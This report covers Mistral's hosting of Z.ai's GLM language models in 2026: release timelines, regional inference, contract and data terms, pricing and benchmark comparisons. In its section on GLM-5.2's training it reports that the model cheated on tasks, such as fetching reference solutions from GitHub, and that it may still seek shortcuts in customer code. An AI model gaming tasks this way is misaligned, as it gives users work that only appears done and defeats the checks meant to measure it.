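# Mistral's hosting of Z.ai's GLM models, August to October 2026

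## Mistral, Z.ai and the summer without a new Mistral model

On 11 August 2026, the French AI company Mistral announced that its platform would run other companies' language models alongside its own. The first was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mistral had promised a new model of its own for that summer but had not released it by the day of the announcement.

The news came in Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), which mentions Z.ai once. The text is mostly about "sovereign AI", the company's term for customers' control over the models they use, where those models run and the computing capacity behind them. Customers could now choose between processing in Europe and in the United States, or pay for a service level with an uptime guarantee. Mistral was also gathering a group of large companies that would commit to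 buying European computing capacity for several years.

Reporters picked it out anyway. Kitson (2026), in *Mistral to host external models, GLM first*, read the step as a move from pure model maker to supplier of infrastructure. Selling other developers' models is ordinary business for a cloud company: Amazon does it through its Bedrock service, as Kitson pointed out, and Mistral's own models are among those on offer there. It is less ordinary for a company that made its name by training models. The choice of guest added to the surprise. Le Recul's *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois*, from a small French site that checks claims about AI, set Mistral's standing as the "European champion" beside the fact that Z.ai had been on a US blacklist since January 2025. (This is the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports of US technology need a licence.)

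Mistral is Europe's best-known developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had worked at DeepMind and Meta, founded the Paris-based company in 2023, according to *What is Mistral AI?* (Staley, 2026). Its first model, Mistral 7B, came out that September under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. Mistral has also sold closed models, but its openness set it apart from OpenAI and Anthropic.

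Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a Beijing company that develops the GLM family of language models. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) ranked Z.ai and Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, highest in reputation among open-weight developers. Z.ai began rolling out GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June 2026.

### What a hosting company sells

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. OpenAI and Anthropic do not release this file. Their customers send prompts through a programming interface and get outputs back, whereas open-weight companies let users download the core of the model (Fortune, 2025). A company in Paris can therefore run a model from Beijing on its own machines if it has the file and a licence that permits the use, without having to send customer requests to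 China. Open weights also let customers inspect a model and adapt it to their own data, which is the benefit Mistral stresses in its announcement.

Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. A developer trains a given version once or a few times, but inference happens with every request. Hosting platforms sell inference by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word.

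Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026), the company's dated list of changes to its service, records the arrival of Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash on 22 October. The model costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, with a discounted rate of $0.03 per million for input that is still in the platform's cache. A programmer who sends 200,000 tokens of source code with a question and gets 10,000 tokens back pays 3 cents for the input and half a cent for the answer. If the next question concerns the same code and the code is still cached, those 200,000 tokens cost 0.6 cents.

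The model's context window, the most tokens it can process at once, is one million, so this exchange fills about a fifth of it.

GLM 5.3 Flash is a mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion parameters, of which 18 billion, or under 6%, are active for each token. Much of the network consists of parts called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This reduces the arithmetic but saves little memory, because the next token may need different experts and the machine has to keep all of them ready. Mistral's main model in the summer of 2026 was dense, meaning that every token passed through all 128 billion of its parameters. It therefore did roughly seven times as much arithmetic per token as GLM 5.3 Flash, at less than half the total size.

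### What Mistral released between April and August

That dense model was Mistral Medium 3.5. InfoQ's *Mistral Adds Remote Agents and Work Mode to Le Chat* (2026) lists its main features as a context window of up to 256,000 tokens, open weights under a modified MIT licence, and a setting for how much the model reasons on each request. A company could run it on a few graphics processors.

Medium 3.5 also consolidated Mistral's range. Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, the model's download page, calls it the company's first flagship "merged" model, with instruction-following, reasoning and coding in one set of weights. It replaced Medium 3.1 and the Magistral reasoning models in Le Chat, Mistral's assistant, and Devstral 2 in Vibe, its coding agent. A year earlier, Mistral could release a new Magistral or Devstral even when it had no new general model. Now that one model did all three jobs,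 none of them got an update until Mistral replaced it.

Mistral AI (2026) announced two models after May 2026, Robostral Navigate and Shieldstral, so the common summary that Mistral shipped no new model after that month is not literally true. Both announcements appeared in the news feed on Mistral's website, but its changelog leaves them out. The table combines the two sources.

| Date in 2026 | Release | What it is for |
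|---|---|---|
| 28 April | Medium 3.5 | General-purpose: language, reasoning, coding, images |
| 23 June | OCR 4 | Turning scanned pages and other documents into structured text |
| 30 June | Leanstral 1.5 | Writing formal proofs in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked mathematics |
| 8 July | Robostral Navigate | Steering robots with a single camera (8 billion parameters) |
| 16 July | OCR 4.1 | Update of OCR 4 |
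| 4 August | Shieldstral | Classifying text and images as safe or unsafe (3 billion parameters) |

Mistral released five models or updates in the six weeks from 23 June to 4 August, all of them specialised. Mistral AI's *Research* page separates general-purpose models, for "reasoning, language, multimodal understanding, and coding", from specialist ones for documents, audio, robotics and physical systems. A company that wanted an AI agent to work through a large codebase could not use Shieldstral or OCR 4 for that.

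Mistral released the text-to-speech model Voxtral TTS on 23 March and the Voxtral 3 models on 20 October. The changelog lists no new Voxtral model in between, so this family of speech models is not a counterexample, though it is also sometimes cited as one.

Two entries are harder to classify. Leanstral 1.5 is a language model that writes code, so it could count as general-purpose on a generous reading of Mistral's own definition. But it is an update of an experimental model for one proof language, and Mistral withdrew it after three months. Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium appears undated on the research page, between a model from March and one from July. Mistral files it under applied AI and describes it as a "localized" multimodal model. It isn't in the changelog, so it looks more like an adaptation for particular users than a new model for the platform's customers.

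The phrase "since May" may come from Mistral's news feed, which dates the post about Medium 3.5 to 22 May, though it could just as well be loose counting. Mistral's changelog lists the model under 28 April, and Claw Times, a small news site, gives 29 April. The post can't have first appeared on 22 May, since *Mistral Releases Medium 3.5 and Remote Agents in Vibe Environment* (2026), a note on a personal site, described both the model and the accompanying coding agents on 30 April. Somebody at Mistral was probably re-saving pages that afternoon in May, because an older-looking post about connectors is time-stamped 13 minutes earlier.

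Part of the common statement is true. After 28 April 2026, Mistral released no new general-purpose language model until 6 October, when it previewed Mistral Large 4. The evidence for this gap is good but not perfect. The changelog lists no such release, but it is clearly incomplete, as it also lacks an entry for the arrival of GLM-5.2. The news feed has no general-purpose launch between April and late August either, and a company is unlikely to release a flagship model without a post about it.

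On 11 August, the gap since Mistral's last new model stood at 105 days, which was not unusual for the company. According to the changelog, and excluding reasoning-only, coding and experimental models, Mistral had gone 112 days between Medium 3.1 in August 2025 and Large 3 that December, and another 104 days before Small 4 in March 2026. The gap became unusual later, when it reached 161 days. The impatience in August had other causes, including one the chief executive had created.

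### The model promised for the summer

In mid-June 2026 Mistral was getting more attention than usual in France, partly because of a viral meme called "Chaton Fat" and a government plan. Mensch used the moment to post several messages about the company's strategy. The main news, which Baba Aissa (2026) reported on 17 June in *« On s’est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »*, was that Mistral planned to release a new open-weight model that summer, with early access in July.

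Six hours later on the same news site, Baba Aissa (2026), in *Le timing est cruel*, presented GLM-5.2 as a free model that anyone could host, close behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and level with or ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on some coding tests. Mistral had announced an open-weight model for later in the year, but Z.ai's was already available.

July then passed without a public preview in either Mistral's changelog or its news feed. The only models the company presented that month were for robots, documents and formal proofs (the post on the last of these, Leanstral 1.5, appeared on 2 July, two days after its release). Selected customers may have tried the new model privately, since neither list would show such a trial. On 11 August, Mistral still had six weeks of summer left to keep its larger promise. Its best general model available to customers that day was Medium 3.5, then three and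 a half months old.

Mistral also missed the summer, by about two weeks. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* opened the preview on 6 October and put off the weights until the end of that month, which is arguably the date that matters for an "open-weight model". None of this was known in August, so it would be unfair to read the hosting announcement as an admission of a delay that had not fully happened. Still, the order of events was awkward, because the first large open-weight model for coding to join Mistral's platform after the June promise came from another company.

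### How the press rated Mistral

When Large 4 finally appeared, Lellouche (2026) recalled in *Mistral relance la France dans la course à l'IA* that detractors had for many months described Mistral as left behind by both Chinese open models and the American giants. Articles from that summer confirm this, though some present the defeat as more final than others do.

On 23 June, Le Monde Informatique published one of the bluntest assessments of Mistral, *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?*, a column adapted from the American magazine Computerworld. The columnist wrote that the company had clearly been outdistanced in the race for language models, and more so since Anthropic's Claude Mythos. He admitted that he had not thought about Mistral for a year or longer. He wrote that Mistral would not be the company to bet on if the AI market were only a race to build the largest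 and most versatile model. But he thought corporate buyers would sooner or later want from AI the security, predictability and control that they expect from other software, and he saw a real advantage for Mistral there.

An undated article on the French developer site Developpez, *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, blamed a shortage of computing power and funding for the ground Mistral had lost to American and Chinese firms, but noted that its revenue was growing. *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, from the investment research firm Sacra, placed the turning point earlier, in the winter of 2024–25, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 and R1 and took over as the developer of the cheapest and most capable open models. According to Sacra, Mistral then stopped trying to win as an open-model laboratory and turned to selling private installations and support to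 large companies.

Coverage of the Chinese models was warmer. In the first days of July, three outlets ran headlines about GLM-5.2, and all three compared it with American companies. Chen (2026) did so from Taipei in *China's Z.ai ramps up AI rivalry with Anthropic, OpenAI via GLM-5.2*. AsiaOne's *A new, inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) suggested that the old choice between cheap Chinese models and better American ones might be ending. Even Euronews, a European outlet, used Anthropic as the benchmark in *What is GLM 5.2?* (2026). On 20 July, Gouin-Peyrot's *L'IA made in China défie les géants de la Silicon Valley* (2026) added Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, whose makers claimed to be close to the leaders and were betting on openness, a pitch Mistral had once made.

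Staley's profile, updated on the same day (20 July), still introduced Mistral as Europe's leading AI startup, with open-weight models that rival those of larger American competitors. Mistral could lead Europe and also be well behind the leading Chinese developer.

Scores from the spring help to explain the shift in mood. Claw Times reported Mistral's own result of 77.6% for Medium 3.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source software. That put it ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B A17B (397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active). The 30 April note on the personal site compared the same score with Claude Sonnet 4.5's and also put Mistral ahead. These were respectable results, but Sonnet 4.5 dated from September 2025, seven months earlier. By mid-June the French press was treating Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the models to beat. By 20 July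 Alibaba had moved from Qwen 3.5 to Qwen 3.8, but Mistral's model in any such comparison was still Medium 3.5.

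## How Mistral served the GLM models

Mistral served GLM-5.2 to customers through the same API as Medium 3.5. Developers with a Mistral account could use it without a contract with Z.ai by changing the model name in their requests.

### The offer of 11 August

Until then, as Techzine's *Mistral to host external models, Chinese Z.ai to be first* points out, Mistral had run only Mistral models. In its announcement Mistral AI promised that GLM-5.2 and later third-party models would have the same infrastructure, regional controls and service commitments as its own. Two products gave that promise its content: Regional Endpoints, the choice between Europe and the United States, which became generally available that day, and the Priority Tier, the service level with the uptime guarantee, which was still in public preview and also offers custom rate limits. Mistral called itself the only European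 AI lab to sell both. (Nobody needed European Compute Units, Mistral's name for the long-term capacity deals, to use GLM.)

Mistral accepts much less responsibility for what the model does than for how it runs the model. New contract terms took effect on 5 August. According to ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Additional Product Terms* (2026), an automated record of changes to such documents, Mistral supplies third-party models "as is", without warranties, and disclaims liability for them as far as the law allows. It also has no duty to indemnify customers against intellectual property claims over GLM.

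Mistral promised the same regions and service levels for GLM as for its own models, but its contract gave GLM customers weaker legal protection. *Mistral Lays Groundwork for Data Sovereignty With Regional AI Inference* (2026), an article by the German IT company Fame Systems, overstates the terms by saying that GLM would come with the same contractual commitments as Mistral's own models.

One part of the disclaimer dates from November 2025, when Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) took effect. Under those terms, Mistral does not count as the "provider" of a third party's product for the purposes of the EU's AI Act. The provider of a general-purpose model must give business customers documentation of its capabilities and limits. Mistral supplies this for its own models, but a customer using GLM would have to get it from Z.ai.

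### 6 August or 11 August

Mistral AI's technical documentation page for the model, *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026), is dated 6 August, five days before the announcement. This can't be Z.ai's own release date, because Z.ai had been rolling the model out since 13 June. It fits the contract terms of 5 August, which ConductAtlas captured on 8 August.

The most likely explanation is that Mistral put the model on its platform on Thursday 6 August and waited until the following Tuesday to publicise it. However, Mistral wrote on 11 August that its platform "will support" third-party models, which Techzine took to mean "soon". The changelog has no entry for GLM-5.2, so it can't be used to check the date. A reasonable date for the listing is 6 August, and the public offer was certainly made on 11 August, but it is still unclear when ordinary customers could first call the model.

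### One request, from prompt to invoice

Suppose a software company in Lyon wants GLM-5.2 to find a bug. Its program sends Mistral a request containing the company's access key, the model name zai-glm-5-2, the question and the relevant code. So far, only the customer and Mistral are involved. Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) sets out their roles under European data protection law. The customer is the controller, which decides why personal data is processed, and Mistral is the processor, which acts on the customer's instructions.

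The address to which the program sends the request decides the region. According to Mistral AI's *Regional inference*, there are three:

- The global address is the default. Mistral makes no commitment about where it processes these requests.
- The EU address leads to several data centres in the European Union and in the countries of the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland).
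- The US address leads to several data centres in the United States.

A company that picks Mistral because it is French but keeps the default API address has no assurance that its code stays in Europe. Each regional address serves only the models that Mistral hosts in that region, and Mistral tells customers to check the list of models before they send real traffic.

Mistral then puts the request in a queue. Standard requests get best-effort treatment. Under Mistral AI's *Priority Tier*, requests from customers who have arranged for it go ahead of standard traffic when the system is busy. Mistral sets the limits separately for each model, so an arrangement for Medium 3.5 does not cover GLM. Requests over the limit go into the standard queue instead of failing. Each request must include the priority setting, or it gets standard service. The guarantee is 99.5% uptime, which permits about three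 and a half hours of outage in a 30-day month.

The model then runs on graphics processors that Mistral says it manages, though it may not own them or the building they are in. The processors load Z.ai's weights, process the prompt and produce the answer one token at a time. Z.ai has no part in this step because Mistral controls the software that reads the weights.

Z.ai almost certainly receives neither the prompt nor the answer. This is an inference from how hosting works and from Mistral's account of who handles the data, which does not mention Z.ai. Mistral did not explicitly promise this in its August announcement.

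Mistral operates the GLM service it sells. Microsoft also lists GLM-5.2 in its Foundry catalogue, but the American company Fireworks AI runs the inference. Microsoft's *FW-GLM-5.2* warns customers that their data will leave Microsoft's systems and that Foundry's data-residency documentation will not apply.

Finally, Mistral returns the answer and bills the customer for the tokens. In coding work, the answer is often a function call, which asks the customer's own program to do something, such as run a test. The program then sends the result back as a new request, which goes through the same steps. Function calling is the only kind of tool that works on the regional addresses. Mistral's Agents, Batch service and file storage do not work there, and the regional guarantee does not cover jobs that depend on them. Account settings, access keys, billing records and usage statistics may also be stored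 outside the chosen region.

### Sub-processors and stored prompts

Mistral AI states one exception to the regional promise, which is that some data may go to sub-processors outside the region, in transfers it calls "limited" and "safeguarded". A sub-processor is another company that does part of the processing on Mistral's behalf. The announcement does not specify which data may be transferred or how much, and refers readers to the Trust Center, the part of Mistral's website that lists its sub-processors.

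Customers have little say over that list. Under the Mistral AI addendum, they authorise sub-processors in general and in advance. When Mistral adds one, a customer has ten days to object in writing, and only on data protection grounds. After that, Mistral treats the new company as approved. If the two sides can't agree, Mistral may end the contract or withdraw the affected product. Mistral remains liable if a sub-processor fails in its data protection duties, and a transfer to a country without an EU adequacy decision needs legal safeguards such as the EU's standard contractual clauses.

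Schneider (2025) reported in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA* that Mistral had added the United States to the places where it handled personal data on Google's cloud, previously only Ireland. In the same revision, Mistral stopped promising to email customers about "any changes" to its list of sub-processors and promised notice only when it added or replaced one. That narrower wording is still in the addendum of March 2026, so a sub-processor already on the list could start working in another country without customers getting an email. Regional Endpoints, which became generally available 18 months after that revision, restrict where inference happens but leave the sub-processor exception in place. Critics of the hosting later argued over how much control customers had.

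Choosing a region also does not stop Mistral from keeping a copy of the conversation. According to Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company keeps what customers send through most of its APIs, and the answers, for 30 days to detect abuse. That policy does not apply to personal data that a business processes through Mistral. But the addendum for businesses allows the same monitoring, with the same exception, so the 30-day period probably applies to them too.

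The exception is zero data retention, under which Mistral stores prompts and answers only as long as it needs to produce the answer. According to Mistral AI's *Zero data retention*, customers have to ask for this and give a reason, and Mistral may refuse. The option covers ordinary chat requests, which is how a program would normally call GLM, but not Agents, Batch or stored files, which can't work without keeping data.

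Mistral treats location and retention as separate controls and tells customers that they may need both. The company in Lyon would therefore have to use the EU address, obtain approval for zero retention and avoid the features that neither control covers. If it only used the EU address, its source code would pass through a European data centre and then remain in Mistral's records for a month.

Zero retention is also unavailable for experimental models and those in public preview. Under these rules, a customer that required zero retention in October could use GLM-5.3, which was generally available by then, but not yet Mistral's own new flagship, Mistral Large 4, which was in public preview.

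According to Mistral AI's *Privacy*, the company does not train models on data sent through its API. But ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* (2026), another automated summary, reports that the terms of 5 August make an exception for experimental and preview models, which a customer's opt-out for other products does not cover.

### What "without Mistral modifications" means

Mistral AI's documentation page for GLM-5.2 states that the company serves the model "without Mistral modifications" and does not elaborate. This probably means that Mistral uses the weights Z.ai published and has not trained the model further, whether to improve its French, change which requests it refuses, or fit it to European customers. If so, the behaviors Z.ai trained into GLM-5.2 remain when it runs on Mistral's machines.

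This is useful to a developer who has already tested GLM-5.2 elsewhere, since the results should largely carry over. They may not match exactly, because each host chooses the processors, the serving software and the numerical precision of the weights. Lower precision saves memory but can slightly change the answers, and it isn't clear whether Mistral meant its statement to cover precision. Mistral's published limits are a context window of one million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens.

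Mistral's terms allow automated monitoring of how customers use the platform, even when Mistral leaves a model's weights unchanged. This monitoring works outside the model. A request that GLM would have answered could still break Mistral's usage policy.

### From GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3

GLM-5.2 was Mistral's current GLM model for less than two months. Mistral AI made GLM-5.3 generally available on 28 September 2026 and deprecated GLM-5.2 the next day, according to its changelog. The older model would keep working until its scheduled retirement on 31 October, which gave customers 32 days to change the model name in their programs and check that everything still worked. That was short notice for a large company, but Mistral gave only one day for its own OCR 4.0, which it deprecated on 29 September and retired on the 30th.

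Mistral offered both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 later than Z.ai did. GLM-5.2 appeared on Mistral's platform almost eight weeks after Z.ai began the rollout to its own subscribers. For GLM-5.3, the price comparison in AnotherWrapper's *GLM-5.3 vs Ministral 3 (3B Reasoning 2512)* (2026) shows that Z.ai was already selling access by 25 August, about five weeks before Mistral's general release. Mistral may not have caused all of that delay, because a developer can sell access to a model before publishing the weights. When GLM-5.4 came out in December, Mistral offered it on the first day.

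### What it cost

A coding agent is a useful example for working out the bill, because it resends much of the same material with every request. Suppose that over one session it sends 0.5 million new input tokens and 1.5 million that Mistral still has in its cache, and receives 0.1 million output tokens. The session takes several requests, because two million input tokens would not fit into one. According to Mistral AI's *Models and inference*, caching lets Mistral reuse work it has already done on a prompt when the next one begins the same way.

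The session costs $0.70 for new input tokens (at $1.40 per million), $0.21 for cached tokens (at $0.14 per million) and $0.44 for output tokens (at $4.40 per million), for a total of $1.35.

That bill is right for GLM-5.4 but too low for GLM-5.2 as Mistral first sold it. Mistral AI gave the three prices in *GLM-5.4 is now available*, dated 2 December, and described them as the same as those for GLM-5.3. The earlier list in Mistral AI's *Pricing*, from the weeks when GLM-5.2 was the only third-party model Mistral offered, has the same input and output prices but a price of $0.26 for cached tokens. At that price, the cached part of the session costs $0.39 and the whole session $1.53.

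It is unclear when the cached price fell. The changelog of 29 September lists GLM-5.3 at "the same price" as GLM-5.2. Mistral may have cut the cached price for both models by then, or for GLM-5.3 later, or the entry may refer only to the two main prices. The new cached price is exactly a tenth of the normal input price, which matches the largest caching discount Mistral advertises.

Mistral AI adds a ten percent regional surcharge if the customer uses the EU or US address. The surcharge applies to new input, cached input and output, so the $1.35 session costs $1.49 and the $1.53 session costs $1.68. Mistral AI adds no surcharge on the global address, but makes no commitment about location.

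Mistral AI charges 1.75 times the list price for priority service, which raises the price of the $1.35 session to $2.36. Mistral's documentation of the two surcharges does not cover how they combine. With both, the session would cost about $2.50 if Mistral adds the percentages together and about $2.60 if it applies one on top of the other.

Mistral started out in August with the same prices as Z.ai, adding only the surcharge for a guaranteed region. AllMind AI's *GLM-5.3 hits the API at $1.4/$4.4 per million tokens* reports that Z.ai charged $1.40, $0.26 and $4.40 for GLM-5.3, unchanged from GLM-5.2.

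Other European companies sold GLM too. EUrouter, a service that passes requests on to European hosts, lists eight providers for the model on its page *glm 5.2*, including Mistral and the French cloud company Scaleway. According to *GLM 5.3*, a page by the London company Doubleword, Doubleword charges almost the same as Mistral for immediate answers from GLM-5.3 and half as much for those that can wait up to 24 hours. The table leaves out Mistral's surcharges.

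| Seller and model | New input, per million | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | Example session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, GLM-5.2 (first price list) | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $1.53 |
| Mistral, GLM-5.4 (December) | $1.40 | $0.14 | $4.40 | $1.35 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $0.26 | $4.40 | $1.53 |
| Doubleword, GLM-5.3, immediate | $1.40 | $0.28 | $4.40 | $1.56 |
| Doubleword, GLM-5.3, within 24 hours | $0.70 | $0.14 | $2.20 | $0.78 |

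Mistral also gives a 50% discount on batch jobs, but a customer who needs a guaranteed region can't use it, because the regional addresses don't support Batch.

After Mistral cut the cached price, this session cost $1.49 on its EU address, including the surcharge. That is 4 cents less than at Z.ai's own price for GLM-5.3, assuming Z.ai had not changed it since the launch. The saving depends on heavy use of the cache. A customer who sent only new material would still pay Mistral ten percent more than Z.ai for processing in Europe.

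GLM-5.2 was also cheaper than Mistral's own flagship, Medium 3.5, which cost $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens on the same early price list. GLM-5.2's output tokens cost 41% less.

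## What GLM-5.2 added to Mistral's range

GLM-5.2 gave Mistral's customers a model that was cheaper than Medium 3.5 and better at coding, especially on jobs that take an agent hours. It also accepted about four times as much text at once. But it couldn't read images, and its size made it hard for customers to run themselves.

### Built for long coding jobs

Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights under the MIT licence on 16 June 2026, three days after it opened the model to subscribers (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). Z.ai's code page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, gives the model's size as 744 billion parameters, but SemiAnalysis counted 753 billion in the published files (*GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3*). The difference is about the size of one of the model's expert layers, so Z.ai's figure probably leaves out an extra layer that only helps to draft tokens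 ahead of time.

GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion parameters for each token. Most layers send each token to eight of 256 experts and to one additional expert that every token uses. GLM-5.2 therefore does less than a third as much arithmetic per token as Medium 3.5, although it is almost six times as large.

Z.ai focused GLM-5.2's training on what it calls long-horizon tasks, in which an agent reads code, runs commands and corrects its own work over many steps. DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives deep research, performance optimization and complex debugging as examples. In training, earlier GLM models made several attempts at a task and earned more reward for those that beat the average. GLM-5.2's attempts ran so long that Z.ai had to cut them into pieces, which made averages hard to compute, so it switched to a method in which a second model, the critic, judges each attempt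 separately.

The training also had the side effect that GLM-5.2 cheated more often than GLM-5.1, for instance by fetching a reference solution from GitHub instead of solving the problem. Z.ai filtered out suspicious actions, had another language model check them, and fed GLM-5.2 dummy data when it tried a shortcut. This stopped the cheating from earning rewards during training, but the finished model may still look for shortcuts in a customer's code.

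In *GLM-5.2-FP8*, the model's download page, Z.ai reports results from three tests of long tasks that outside groups ran. On one of them, Proximal's FrontierSWE, a set of very hard software engineering problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.4, between GPT-5.5 (72.6) and Claude Opus 4.8 (75.1). On another, PostTrainBench, where an agent has to improve other language models through further training, it scored 34.3. Z.ai lists Opus 4.8 at 37.2 on that test, but DeepLearning.AI lists it at 34.1, so it is unclear whether GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.8 did better.

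SWE-Marathon, run by Abundant AI, tests software work that takes hours. GLM-5.2 scored 13.0, up from GLM-5.1's 1.0, but Opus 4.8 scored 26.0. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reported that GLM-5.2 was only a few percentage points behind Anthropic's Opus models on hours-long coding tasks, which is a fair description of the FrontierSWE results but not of SWE-Marathon's.

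### How a million tokens became affordable

In every layer, an ordinary language model compares each new token with all the earlier tokens in the context. This step, called attention, lets the model connect a function call on line 40,000 with the function's definition. With a million tokens in the context, each layer makes a million comparisons per new token, nearly all of them with irrelevant text.

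GLM-5.2 uses sparse attention, a design Z.ai adopted from DeepSeek. A small component called the indexer gives each earlier token a rough relevance score. The full attention step then uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which is about one in 500 when the context is full.

But the indexer still has to scan the whole context. Each comparison takes little compute, but making a million of them in every layer takes a lot. Z.ai's addition, IndexShare, runs the indexer in one layer out of four and reuses its selection in the next three. Z.ai reports that this cuts the computation per token by a factor of 2.9 with a context of one million tokens.

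That figure implies that without IndexShare, almost seven-eighths of the computation at this length would go into selecting which tokens to look at. Suppose all the other work on a token takes 1 unit of computation, and indexing in every layer takes x, which IndexShare reduces to x/4. Then (1 + x) / (1 + x/4) = 2.9, which gives x ≈ 6.9. A rough count from the layer sizes that SemiAnalysis lists gives nearly the same ratio, so Z.ai's figure is plausible.

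Sparse attention saves little memory, because the next token might depend on any part of the context, so the machine has to keep all of it. GLM-5.2 reduces the memory needed by compressing what it stores to 576 numbers per token in each of its 78 layers. Uncompressed storage for its 64 attention heads would take 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. At one byte per number, a million tokens take up about 45 GB with compression. Without it, they would take up about 2.6 TB, over three times as much as the model.

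Z.ai also made GLM-5.2 generate answers faster. A small draft component proposes several tokens at once, and the main model accepts or rejects them. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.2 accepted an average of 5.47 tokens at a time, up from 4.56 for GLM-5.1.

GLM-5.2 may still not make good use of a long context. According to The Decoder, Z.ai wrote that a context of a million tokens "is easy to claim" but harder to keep reliable in real engineering work. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested the model's reasoning over long texts, and GLM-5.2 scored 78.3% on the general test and 12.8% on the medical one.

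### GLM-5.2 against Medium 3.5

Mistral Medium 3.5 and GLM-5.2 are hard to compare cleanly because testers kept revising their benchmarks during 2026. The Vals Index, a composite of tests that the company Vals AI runs itself, including one on repairing software, comes closest to a clean comparison. In Vals AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026), the model scored 52.8% on 1 May and ranked 32nd of 46. GLM-5.2 scored 65.0% and ranked fifth of 30. Vals AI ran both models at their highest reasoning setting, through their developers' own services.

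The 12-point lead may be inaccurate. Vals AI now lists Medium 3.5 at 34.7%, so it has probably changed the index, and it is unclear which version of the index produced GLM-5.2's score. The lead would be 30 points against the newer figure. The rankings should be less sensitive to such changes, and they also favour GLM-5.2 by a wide margin.

Terminal-Bench is the most useful benchmark for coding agents. The model has to complete a task without help, using a command line in a closed environment. Vals AI measured 30.3% for Medium 3.5 on version 2.0. Artificial Analysis measured 77.9% for GLM-5.2 on version 2.1, slightly below the 81.0% that Z.ai reported. The change of version is unlikely to explain the 48-point gap between the two models.

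On SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software problems on which Mistral reported 77.6% for Medium 3.5, Z.ai published no score for GLM-5.2. But GLM-5, from February 2026, had reached 77.8%, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. By this measure Medium 3.5 was level with a GLM model that was already two versions old when Mistral began hosting. (Vals AI got only 64.7% for Medium 3.5 on its own selection of the same problems, so Mistral's figure may be generous.)

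| Test | What it measures | Medium 3.5 | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | Composite of several kinds of work | 52.8% in May, 34.7% later (Vals AI) | 65.0% (Vals AI) |
| Terminal-Bench | Completing tasks on a command line | 30.3% on version 2.0 (Vals AI) | 77.9% on version 2.1 (Artificial Analysis) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real problems in open-source software | 77.6% (Mistral AI) | 77.8% for the older GLM-5 (Hugging Face) |
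| Telecom customer service | Solving a customer's problem with software tools | 91.4% on τ³ (Mistral AI) | 99.1% on the older τ² (Artificial Analysis) |

GLM-5.2's score of 51 on the Intelligence Index can't be compared directly with Medium 3.5's score of 5, because they come from different versions of the index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1, as Artificial Analysis (2026) announced on 16 June, which made it the best open-weight model at the time. Medium 3.5's score is from version 5.0.1 and appears in Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Medium 3.5の知能、性能、料金の分析*, the Japanese edition of its page on the model. Version 5.0.1 is much harder. For example, it includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which GLM-5.2 gets 1%. Even the move from version 4.1 to 4.3 cut GLM-5.2's score to 34, as Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* shows.

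Programmers' choices are consistent with the tests. OpenCode's *Compare AI models*, which covers users of the OpenCode coding agent, recorded 654,000 users of GLM-5.2 over about two months in the summer of 2026 and no usage of Medium 3.5. This is weak evidence about quality, since Mistral directs its own users to Vibe, but it suggests that many developers already knew GLM-5.2 when Mistral began to offer it.

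### Where Medium 3.5 was better

Medium 3.5 reads images as well as text. Mistral AI trained its image-processing part from scratch so that it could handle pictures of different sizes and shapes. A customer who wants to show a model a screenshot of a broken web page or a chart from a report can't use GLM-5.2. Z.ai has a separate family of models for images, but Willison noted that the latest, GLM-5V-Turbo, did not have open weights, so Mistral could not download it as it could GLM-5.2.

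GLM-5.2's inability to see images matters less for programming than one might expect. It ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, on a leaderboard where people vote on web pages that models have built. Willison was impressed because he had assumed that a model needed to see images to be great at such work.

Medium 3.5 may also write faster. Artificial Analysis measured 145 tokens per second for it, and DeepLearning.AI gives 103 for GLM-5.2, though these speeds depend heavily on the host and the date. GLM-5.2 used 43,000 output tokens per task on the June index, compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1, and 37,000 of the 43,000 were for reasoning. Mistral charged 41% less per output token for GLM-5.2 than for Medium 3.5, so GLM-5.2 could write up to 70% more tokens before its output cost more.

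The clearest advantage of Medium 3.5 was its size, at least for customers who wanted a model on their own machines.

### What it takes to run GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2's weights need 753 GB of memory at one byte per parameter, compared with 128 GB for Medium 3.5. Z.ai publishes a version of GLM-5.2 in this one-byte format, called FP8. The full-precision version uses two bytes per parameter and takes up 1.51 TB.

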